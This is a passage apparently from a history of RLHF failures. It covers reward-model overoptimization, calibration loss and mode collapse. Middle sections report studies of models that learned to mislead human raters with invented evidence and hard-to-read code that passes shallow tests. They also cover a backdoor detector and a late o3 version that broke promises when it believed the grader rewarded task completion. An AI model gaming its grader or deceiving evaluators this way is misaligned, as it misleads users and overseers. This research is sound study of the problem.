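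Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Its formula peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, R peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero when d = 7.4. The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where it implies infinitely fast improvement. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when the model has passed the peak.

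Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n no higher than 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula's prediction held. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to existing points, but the test extended the range less than the values of n suggest. Divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so raising n 60-fold increased d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

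Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same value of *a* for every size of reward model, while *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Training on more comparisons also helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than a smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

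The KL penalty was a weak defense against overoptimization. At any given divergence, models trained with and without it had about the same gold score. The penalty limited how far the model moved, much as ending training early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a developer who chooses β is choosing how far to optimize, and needs human judgments to find where true quality peaks.

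Fresh comparisons should do more. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

In the invented example, one long round to d = 7.4 ends with no gain, while two rounds of half that length end with a gain of about 2.6. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but didn't test it. The result fits the Atari experiments, where agents exploited a frozen reward model but not one that kept learning.

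### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Random error in the reward model explains only part of the curve. Suppose its score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a bell curve. Picking high-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the share of the extra score that is real is

V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise),

where V stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. That is disappointing, but more optimization still helps, so noise of this sort cannot make quality fall.

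Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimization will then find answers that are too long. They add in a footnote that they had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. They published this in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

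"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" includes an example in its appendix based on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy reward model with 12 million parameters chose among a language model's answers. It chose "A sponge" from 10 answers, a description of a tornado from 100, and an explanation of potholes from 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado answer below the starting model's average, but it scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge. So the gold model also makes mistakes, and it may share some of them with the proxies, which would hide part of the overoptimization.

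The experiment's larger omission was human raters. Its gold model was correct by definition, so it couldn't reproduce failures caused by rater error, such as the robot hand and the copied summaries. Gao and colleagues call this the experiment's main limitation.

### When raters approve wrong answers

Researchers need tasks with known answers to measure raters' mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a language model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to check it. The researchers compared supervised models of about 7 billion parameters with the same models after RLHF.

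People approved more answers after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more often correct. Approval of answers to questions about a passage rose by 9.4 percentage points when the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' replies. On questions that both the supervised model and the RLHF model got wrong, readers accepted 46.7% of the supervised model's answers and 70.2% of the RLHF model's. In programming, the share of wrong programs that students accepted rose by 18.3 points. The RLHF models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests the students tried.

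The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the model was trained to pass shallow tests. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule after a pilot in which people wrote roughly two simple tests each. The result from the reading passages is better evidence, because those reward models were trained on ordinary human judgments. But three minutes is too short to read roughly 5,000 tokens carefully, and readers with more time might have caught more of the errors.

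Paul Christiano had recommended studying deliberately produced failures, but these can reveal little about how to detect failures that arise by accident. Researchers had trained a model to write flawed code when it met a secret trigger, and had built a detector that read the model's internal activity and caught this behavior almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried the detector on their own models, which nobody had trained to mislead, it did no better than chance.

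### Models that learn what the grader wants

By 2026 researchers were asking whether models learn to pursue a high score for its own sake. A model that aims for the score and a model that aims to help behave the same whenever the grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) rewards helpful answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

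The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. On 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's style preferences over those of users or developers more often, while their choices between other authorities changed little.

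One run of one model is limited evidence. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked rewards, and did not find the effect. Both results may be right, since the two models were trained differently. For now, there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but little evidence about how often it does.

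Researchers have also begun to work out which habits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection, to post-training. In its small simulated example, the reward function ignored a trait, but the trait still became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones.

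A similar rule follows from the ideal solution for RLHF given earlier. Let T be any measurable trait of an answer, such as its length. As the developer lowers β, the average of T changes according to

d E[T] / d(1/β) = Cov(T, r),

where the covariance, Cov(T, r), is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to score higher. In the earlier example, 10% of answers were showy and scored one point more, so the covariance starts at 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. It grows as showy answers become more common. Nobody has to reward length or showiness deliberately for training to increase it.

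Reward-seeking might spread in the same way, because a model that works out what its grader rewards can score well on many different tasks. *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, and in its toy model enough diversity lets the behavior become dominant even when it is very rare at the start. This remains a hypothesis about real models. The o3 training also relied on automated graders, so these results show how the problem has developed since 2022 but not who discovered it in RLHF.

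### What product use added

Users of a finished product can't easily discover overoptimization. They see a model at one point on the curve, after the developer has chosen β and decided when to stop training. They may find its answers long or slick, but they can't tell whether less training would have made them better. To see quality rise and then fall, someone has to train the same model to several degrees and have people judge each version. OpenAI could do this in 2020 with Reddit posts and hired raters. Outside researchers could do it too once they had open weights and some computing power, as Wen and colleagues showed in 2024.

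Researchers didn't need a product to find reward-model overoptimization, because the Atari agents and the Reddit summarizers had already shown it without any customers. Data from products did make the 2022 and 2024 studies more realistic. The gold model in the 2022 study had learned mostly from comparisons of answers to API customers' prompts, and one of the reward models in the 2024 study learned from public votes.

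Supporters of deployment have a better argument about mistaken raters, because real use can expose errors that raters systematically miss. A student who approves a faulty program after ten minutes never has to run it, but a customer who relies on it may find the fault a week later. The developer benefits only if it hears about the fault and connects it to the original answer. A thumbs-up given as soon as the reply appears has the same weakness as a hurried rater's approval. OpenAI later used such ratings as a reward, an episode that is part of the history of sycophancy.

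| Step | Reward model misjudges the raters' wishes | Raters approve a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 2016, for rewards in general | No clear date |
| Observed | June 2017, in Pong | June 2017, with the robot hand |
| Measured | November 2018 in games; September 2020 in summaries | September 2019, as copying; September 2024, against known answers |
| Explained | June 2017, by withholding later comparisons; formulas in October 2022 | September 2019, as a plausible guess |
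| Acted on | June 2017, by collecting comparisons throughout training | June 2017, with visual cues; September 2020, by training the raters |

Developers found nearly every failure listed here through experiments, though the 2019 and 2020 projects were also small trials because they used paid raters. The last row is the most favorable to the laboratories, but each remedy applied only to a particular game, robot or summarizer, and none kept the bias toward length out of ChatGPT.

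## Calibration loss: a fault found by developers' own measurements

Developers probably also discovered calibration loss. To find it, they needed only exam questions with known answers, the model's probabilities, and a copy of the model from before tuning.

If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had gotten 90 right, it would be calibrated at that confidence level, though it would still have given ten wrong answers with 90% confidence. A single answer therefore can't show whether a model is calibrated.

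Researchers usually summarize many answers with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that is right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · | accuracy_m − confidence_m |,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If the same model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and gets 192 of them (64%) right, its ECE is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.08.

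The result depends on whether the bins include every option or only the chosen answer. Suppose the first 100 questions had four options each, and the model split its remaining 10% evenly among the three it didn't choose. Each of those gets 3.3% but is right 10% of the time. Counting all four options gives an error of 0.10 for these questions, while counting only the chosen answer gives 0.20. Researchers use both methods, so their figures are often not comparable. A low error can also be uninformative, because a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

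### Measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found the large ones well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were lettered and the model saw them all before choosing. "As a quick experiment", they also tested a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and it appeared very miscalibrated. They weren't surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

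They then tried a simple correction called temperature, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A T above 1 makes the model less certain. With two options, a T of 2.5 turns 89% into 70%. That one setting largely fixed the calibration on three different sets of questions. Temperature doesn't change which option ranks highest, so the tuned model still had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but training had exaggerated the differences between the options' probabilities.

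The ideal solution for RLHF given earlier shows when a single temperature can work. Suppose the reward happens to rise in proportion to the log of the starting model's probability, so that r = c · log ρ. Then

π ∝ ρ · exp( c · log ρ / β ) = ρ^(1 + c/β),

and a temperature of 1 + c/β restores the starting model exactly. A T of 2.5 would mean that c/β is 1.5. If the reward favors something unrelated to the starting model's probabilities, such as a confident tone, no temperature can fully undo the change. Kadavath and colleagues likewise warned that more intensive training might do damage of a kind that temperature can't repair. The correction is also meant for reading probabilities off a short list of options. A chatbot that chose every word at a temperature of 2.5 would probably write nonsense.

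Anthropic had no public chatbot in July 2022, and the experiment used no customer conversations. Among the failures blamed on RLHF, this is one of the clearest cases of a laboratory finding the fault without relying on public use.

OpenAI published the other early measurement in its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023. The report includes calibration plots for the model before and after tuning, on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the tuned one, about ten times as high. ChatGPT had been public for more than three months by then, but OpenAI could run this test without users. OpenAI did not include a model that had only supervised fine-tuning in the comparison.

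### Why rewarding the best answer distorts probabilities

In next-token prediction, the loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. For example, in a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, answer A might be right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of 70%, its average loss is 0.61. If it gives A 90%, the average loss rises to 0.76, because the loss is much higher when B is right.

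Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the other 30%, and training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, while one that always answers A averages 0.70. The best policy is therefore to put all the probability on A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. Better raters would not fix this overconfidence, because the reward already scores every answer correctly.

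The KL penalty limits the loss of calibration. Answer A earns 0.4 points more than B on average, so with β at 0.3 the ideal tuned model raises the probability of A from 70% to 90%. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.1, it raises it to 99%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) makes the more general point that when the starting model is calibrated, a strong enough penalty keeps the loss of calibration within bounds.

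*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why base models are calibrated. It proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no simple relabeling of its confidence would reduce its prediction loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would reduce the loss. The paper assumes that pretraining finds such easy improvements, which is plausible but unproved. There is no comparable reason to expect reinforcement learning to find them.

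To test this, they ran more than 650 experiments with models of different sizes. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimization. This comparison includes the supervised fine-tuning stage missing from OpenAI's plots, though for a much smaller model and a variant of RLHF.

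*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) provides further evidence that the reward matters. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the calibration error to 0.034 in a small Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning. But supervised training can also harm calibration. In a 2023 study, Zhu and others attributed much of the miscalibration to instruction tuning and machine-written training data.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also made models more overconfident when it used automatically checked answers instead of human preferences. Those models already had calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics before this training, so it made an existing fault worse. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) calls the exact relationship between alignment training, variety of output and calibration an open empirical question.

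### Confidence in words

Chatbot users don't see the model's probabilities, so they judge its confidence by statements such as "I am 80% sure" or by whether it hedges. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. The 2022 and 2023 plots measured only probabilities.

Some researchers were already working on how models express confidence in words. Kadavath and colleagues cite a 2020 project by Mielke and others on making a model's language match its chance of being right, and 2022 work by Lin and others that trained models to express their confidence about arithmetic. In 2023 Tian and others found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, which seemed to offer a way around the calibration loss. Xiong and others found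 that stated confidence still tended to be too high.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They measured both kinds of confidence. These are the errors for two of the models, with the tuned versions in their usual chat format:

| Model | Probabilities, base | Probabilities, tuned | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, tuned |
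|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.456 | 0.713 |

Tuning made both kinds of confidence worse. The stated percentages look especially bad partly because the test asked about each of the four options separately, so a model that expressed high confidence in every option would do very poorly. When the researchers moved the same answer from the model's side of the conversation to the user's, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on how they asked. These comparisons reflect all the tuning each model received, not only RLHF.

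*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) looked for a cause in the reward model. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it found that reward models often prefer answers that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Training then makes the model's wording more confident, just as it makes its answers longer. The reward models' preference may reflect the raters' taste.

A developer could try to reward calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests subtracting from the reward the distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but notes that this requires known answers, which are usually missing for open-ended requests. The penalty would also encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. If an answer is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 =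 0.42 for a stated confidence of 70%, but only 0.30 for a confidence of 100%. Squaring the distance, as in the standard Brier score, fixes this, because the average penalty is then 0.21 at 70% confidence and 0.30 at 100%.

### Could users have noticed first?

Developers had little trouble finding enough questions to measure calibration. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, usually between 84 and 96 will be right, so a score of 70 would be clear evidence of overconfidence. Detecting a gap as small as GPT-4's takes more questions, perhaps several hundred, but MMLU had enough, was public, and came with an answer key.

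Users had a harder time getting the model's probabilities, because ChatGPT didn't show them and OpenAI's API showed them only for some tokens. A user could have estimated them by asking the same question 50 times and counting how often each answer came up, as Nakkiran and colleagues later did. But to show that tuning had caused the miscalibration, that user would also have needed the base model for comparison.

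For a short time, outsiders had nearly everything they needed to find the calibration loss themselves. In early 2023 OpenAI's API offered both text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and code-davinci-002, its base model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from that March, used probabilities from both to study loss of variety. The researchers could probably have tested calibration with the same access, but they learned of the calibration loss from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Commenters noted that OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 and apparently would not offer GPT-4's base model. So outside researchers could have found the fault without a mass product, but Anthropic had published it months earlier.

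Public complaints about ChatGPT's confident tone did not establish that RLHF had worsened its calibration, though they are the best case for crediting the public with the discovery. People noticed the tone as soon as they tried ChatGPT, and within a week Stack Overflow's moderators complained that wrong answers looked good. The complaint mattered because people act on tone. *Linguistic Calibration of Longform Generations* (2024) warns that confident falsehoods lead users to make poor decisions with confidence. But a calibrated model also makes some confident mistakes, so users would have had to count the right answers too. They would also have needed to know whether the base model sounded any less sure, and GPT-3 had been stating falsehoods fluently for years.

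The tone was not always overconfident, either. InstructGPT, for example, had hedged about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Users mostly noticed hallucinations written in a style that gave no warning of them. They deserve some credit for showing that the missing warning mattered, which neither developer's plot could show.

### Newer models and the missing plots

More capable models are often better calibrated. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar average probability were right 55% of the time. Part of such an improvement follows from higher accuracy alone, because a model that is right 93% of the time can't be overconfident by more than seven points. Hard questions leave more room for miscalibration, and *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's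 o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that both models' stated confidence was significantly better calibrated than their predecessors' on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

The improvement doesn't extend to every task. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an error of 0.329 for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on a humor-rating task and 0.624 on a task about emotion in text. A temperature correction, which had worked well on Anthropic's probabilities in 2022, reduced these errors only to 0.136 and 0.351. More flexible corrections brought both to about 0.03 or less, but a correction can do that just by replacing every stated confidence with the average accuracy.

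Developers have mostly stopped publishing the measurement that revealed the fault. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of other test results but no calibration figures. They call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. Some developers report related behavior. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 says that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Those counts help show how often the model guesses, but not whether it is more confident when it guesses right. Developers may still measure calibration privately. Outsiders can test the open-weight models, but for most closed models they can't repeat the comparison with the base model that OpenAI published in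 2023.

| Step | Probabilities | Confidence in words |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | No clear date | No clear date |
| Observed | July 2022, at Anthropic | By 2024, in tuned models |
| Measured | July 2022, as plots; March 2023, with error values | By 2024; June 2026, against base models |
| Explained | July 2022, in a sentence; November 2025, with a partial proof and experiments | October 2024, through reward models |
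| Acted on | No clear date | No clear date |

Anthropic's temperature correction does not belong in the last row because it was part of an experiment. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced a product change along with its finding.

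## Mode collapse: did outside users see what developers missed?

An answer key can show that a model is overconfident, but to notice that a model keeps writing the same thing, someone has to compare many of its outputs. By late 2022 a user of OpenAI's API had spent months doing this. The user described the fault vividly and called it "mode collapse", a name that remained in use, but attributed it to the wrong training method.

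### What janus found

A researcher writing as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. It compared OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. Given the prompt "are bugs real?", davinci continued in many different ways. The tuned model kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. janus called this mode collapse, after a common fault of image-generating networks that learn to produce only a few kinds of picture.

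Random numbers were a cleaner test. When janus asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Rewording the prompt could change the tuned model's favorite, usually to 33 or 42, and the favorite had a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% under an even spread. People are bad at picking random numbers too, so janus also asked for the roll of a fair die, and the tuned model favored the highest number. Its numbers became fairly even only when the prompt looked like a Python programming session, so it could still produce varied numbers but rarely did in conversation.

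When janus asked for stories in the style of the forum 4chan about a lawyer working for LaMDA, a Google chatbot, the narrator kept walking out just as the plot began to develop. janus also edited the model's answers partway through and let it continue. After janus inserted a remark about people who naively mistake shadows for substance, the answer about whether bugs are real still ended with exactly the same sentence as before, that it is up to the individual to decide. The answer leaned toward bugs being real only after further edits. janus called such endings attractors and had found none like them in the base model.

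The examples janus gave are hand-picked. When a reader reran the bare question about bugs, the model opened with the noncommittal answer about 36% of the time and with "Yes" about 38% of the time. The noncommittal answer is still a poor response to an easy question, but the model's answers vary more than janus's examples suggest.

### Why a higher temperature did not help

Raising the model's temperature did not restore the variety in its answers. Little changed at 1.4. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, and until then it was still leading toward the usual noncommittal answer. This is evidence against an explanation some people gave janus, that the model was merely behaving as if its temperature had been turned down.

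An invented example shows why. Suppose the model gives its favorite next token a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives 0.99% between them, and 40,000 nonsensical tokens the remaining 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.4 the favorite still has 91%. At 1.9 it drops to 41%, but nearly half of the probability now goes to nonsense and only 11% to the sensible alternatives. (Anthropic's temperature correction for calibration avoided this problem because it applied only to a few lettered options.)

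The tuned model's ranking of the numbers from 0 to 100 also seemed unrelated to davinci's, so training had done more than sharpen existing preferences, and a higher temperature can undo only sharpening. janus later thought that davinci was probably not the base model for text-davinci-002, which weakens this comparison. However, the likelier candidate, code-davinci-002, had much the same preferences as davinci.

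### The wrong training method

In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF. On 19 November janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explaining that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, using human demonstrations and model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. janus had discussed the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. A clue had been public since January, when OpenAI wrote in a side note to its InstructGPT announcement that the models on the API were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in the paper.

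The correction also applies to text-davinci-001, so the customers who had told OpenAI by August 2022 that InstructGPT was less creative than the base models were probably using models without RLHF too. Their complaint is good evidence that tuning can reduce variety, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

The correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause. In the comments on the update, a reader reported that Jan Leike of OpenAI had told them the top-rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on their samples may have copied a narrowness that RLHF had produced.

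Selecting samples by rating can also make a model's answers less varied without any reinforcement learning. Suppose half of a model's answers are plain and half are unusual, and raters give full marks to 30% of the plain ones and 3% of the unusual ones. If only the answers with full marks are kept, 91% of them are plain, and a model that imitates them well will give plain answers 91% of the time. Someone who sees only the finished model can't distinguish this from the effect of a reward, and OpenAI had published neither the training data nor the models from each stage.

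### A test on a model with RLHF

OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. In March 2023 *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also from Conjecture, reported that the new model did not settle on 97 when asked for a random number. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently more varied than the tuned ones. The departing-lawyer pattern also appeared in stories from davinci, which had no tuning, with somebody leaving in six of the first ten.

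That last result is weak because the test ran davinci at a temperature of 0.3, where almost any model will repeat itself. A model that splits 60% to 40% between two continuations at a temperature of 1 chooses the likelier one 79% of the time at 0.3.

The post also gave a reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from supervised fine-tuning. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the model near its starting point, and developers seldom use such a penalty in supervised fine-tuning. The post added that samples from RLHF models were unlikely to have caused the collapse in text-davinci-002, because text-davinci-003 showed no collapse. This doesn't follow, since text-davinci-003 came later and may have differed from whatever earlier models supplied the samples.

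Readers' main criticism concerned the measure. The test used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

For an even choice among 101 numbers, the entropy H is 6.7 bits. If one number has a probability of 70% and the others share the rest equally, H falls to 2.9 bits. Entropy measures variety well for a single number but poorly for a story. Suppose a model can phrase each of 20 sentences in four equally likely ways without changing the plot. It can then produce about a trillion different texts, so its entropy is high, but a reader will still complain that it tells only one story.

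The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this objection in the comments and suggested comparing the meaning of whole texts using embeddings (lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers). The post's author had tried this with OpenAI's embeddings but gave up because they assigned very different numbers to similar answers.

Gwern also disputed the conclusion, drawing on experience with the models. Gwern wrote that anyone who generated more than a few poems noticed that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 kept rhyming after being told not to, sometimes while denying it. After several hours of trying to write Japanese waka verse, Gwern had no usable poem from text-davinci-003, whose attempts were "hopelessly Hallmarkesque", while text-davinci-002 changed topics and forms easily. Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003.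 These judgments reflect one person's taste, and nobody counted the poems, but they concern a model that was in fact trained with RLHF and describe a kind of sameness that a test on random numbers would miss. The post's author agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure and said the post hadn't meant to call janus's results wrong.

### What OpenAI had seen by 2020

OpenAI's researchers had known about the danger for at least two years. In September 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty partly to deter the model "from collapsing to a single mode". janus found an example of this collapse in an appendix to the 2020 paper, which prints summaries by a model that the researchers had overoptimized. The model fitted post after post into one template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise".

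*Mysteries of mode collapse* retells another case, which janus heard from Paul Christiano. While Christiano was at OpenAI, staff accidentally overoptimized a model for positive sentiment. The model ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it had to continue. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The reward model may have assigned weddings a higher probability of being positive than anything else, which would have made them the highest-scoring ending for every story. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't look into it further.

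Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, so the wedding-party incident happened well over a year before janus's experiments. But the story is second-hand, and its earliest public record is janus's own post, so it can't establish an earlier date of discovery. OpenAI published the 2020 appendix at the time, so that document can be used to date the discovery earlier.

Both cases involved models that OpenAI had pushed too far and would not have released. A milder loss of variety in a good model is harder to see. Raters and reward models judge one answer at a time, so a model is not penalized for giving every user the same excellent joke. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no measure of individual outputs can detect this, since each output is good, and that most RLHF training includes no measure of variety. Stiennon and colleagues ran their final human evaluations at a temperature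 of zero, where a model always chooses its most likely next token, because the summaries were better that way. At that setting, even a very varied model writes only one summary per post.

Some researchers looked at variety before ChatGPT. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits Bai and others at Anthropic with reporting that RLHF models have low entropy. Khalifa and others in 2021, and Perez and others in 2022, had measured a loss of variety in particular settings by counting overlaps in the outputs' wording. None of this shows that OpenAI knew how a poet would react to its finished models.

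### How the reward narrows the output

A slight preference can remove most of the variety under the ideal solution for RLHF given earlier, π ∝ ρ · exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to tell either of two jokes, and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that joke by e^5, or about 148. The ideal tuned model then tells it 99.3% of the time, although the raters may have liked the other joke nearly as much.

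In May 2022, six months before janus's post, Korbak and colleagues had described the extreme case, training with no penalty, and called the result distribution collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to training with a penalty in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They note that at a commonly used β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 points between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 10^43. Better data or more computing power wouldn't help, because a collapsed model is a correct solution to the training objective.

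Two answers with different scores end up equally likely only if the gap between their scores happens to match their difference in starting probability:

r(x, b) − r(x, a) = β log( ρ(a|x) / ρ(b|x) ).

If answer a starts out ten times as likely as answer b and β is 0.1, b needs a score 0.23 points higher than a's to become equally likely. If b scores half a point higher, it becomes about 15 times as likely as a. If their scores are equal, a remains ten times as likely as b, whatever the value of β. Automatic checks that give every correct answer one point therefore never make an unusual correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

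GX-Chen and colleagues turned this condition into a remedy. Their method picks out the answers that score above some threshold, takes the one the starting model finds likeliest, z, and replaces the score of every other good answer y with

r(x, z) + β log( ρ(z|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Answers that were rarer at the start get a larger bonus. Substituting this score into the ideal solution cancels ρ(y|x) and makes all the good answers equally likely. The change takes two lines of pseudocode, and it improved quality and variety in their experiments with language models and models that design molecules.

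### Which stage of training removes variety

Once researchers outside OpenAI had open weights, they could test the effect of each training stage. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. They compared a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning to one that also had RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and the researchers measured how much the summaries differed in wording, meaning and logic.

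After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but about equally varied in logic. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The researchers believed this was the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model toward one style whatever the prompt, which is close to what janus had suspected. When they used the reward model only to select the best of 16 supervised summaries, those for different posts remained at least as varied in wording and meaning as before, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety.

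Kirk and colleagues also tested models that follow general instructions, which are closer to ChatGPT, and saw no meaningful difference in variety between the supervised and RLHF models. They suspected that their measures suited only short texts. The supervised model had also learned from answers by text-davinci-003, a model trained with RLHF, so its own answers may already have lacked variety.

One result from Kirk and colleagues doesn't fit easily with the mathematical explanation. When they increased the KL penalty, the summaries of each post became worse and less varied, although in the ideal solution a larger penalty should preserve more of the supervised model's variety. A penalty strong enough to leave the supervised model unchanged would have to restore the variety, but variety fell within the range they tried. Training may have stopped well short of the ideal solution or reached a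 different one.

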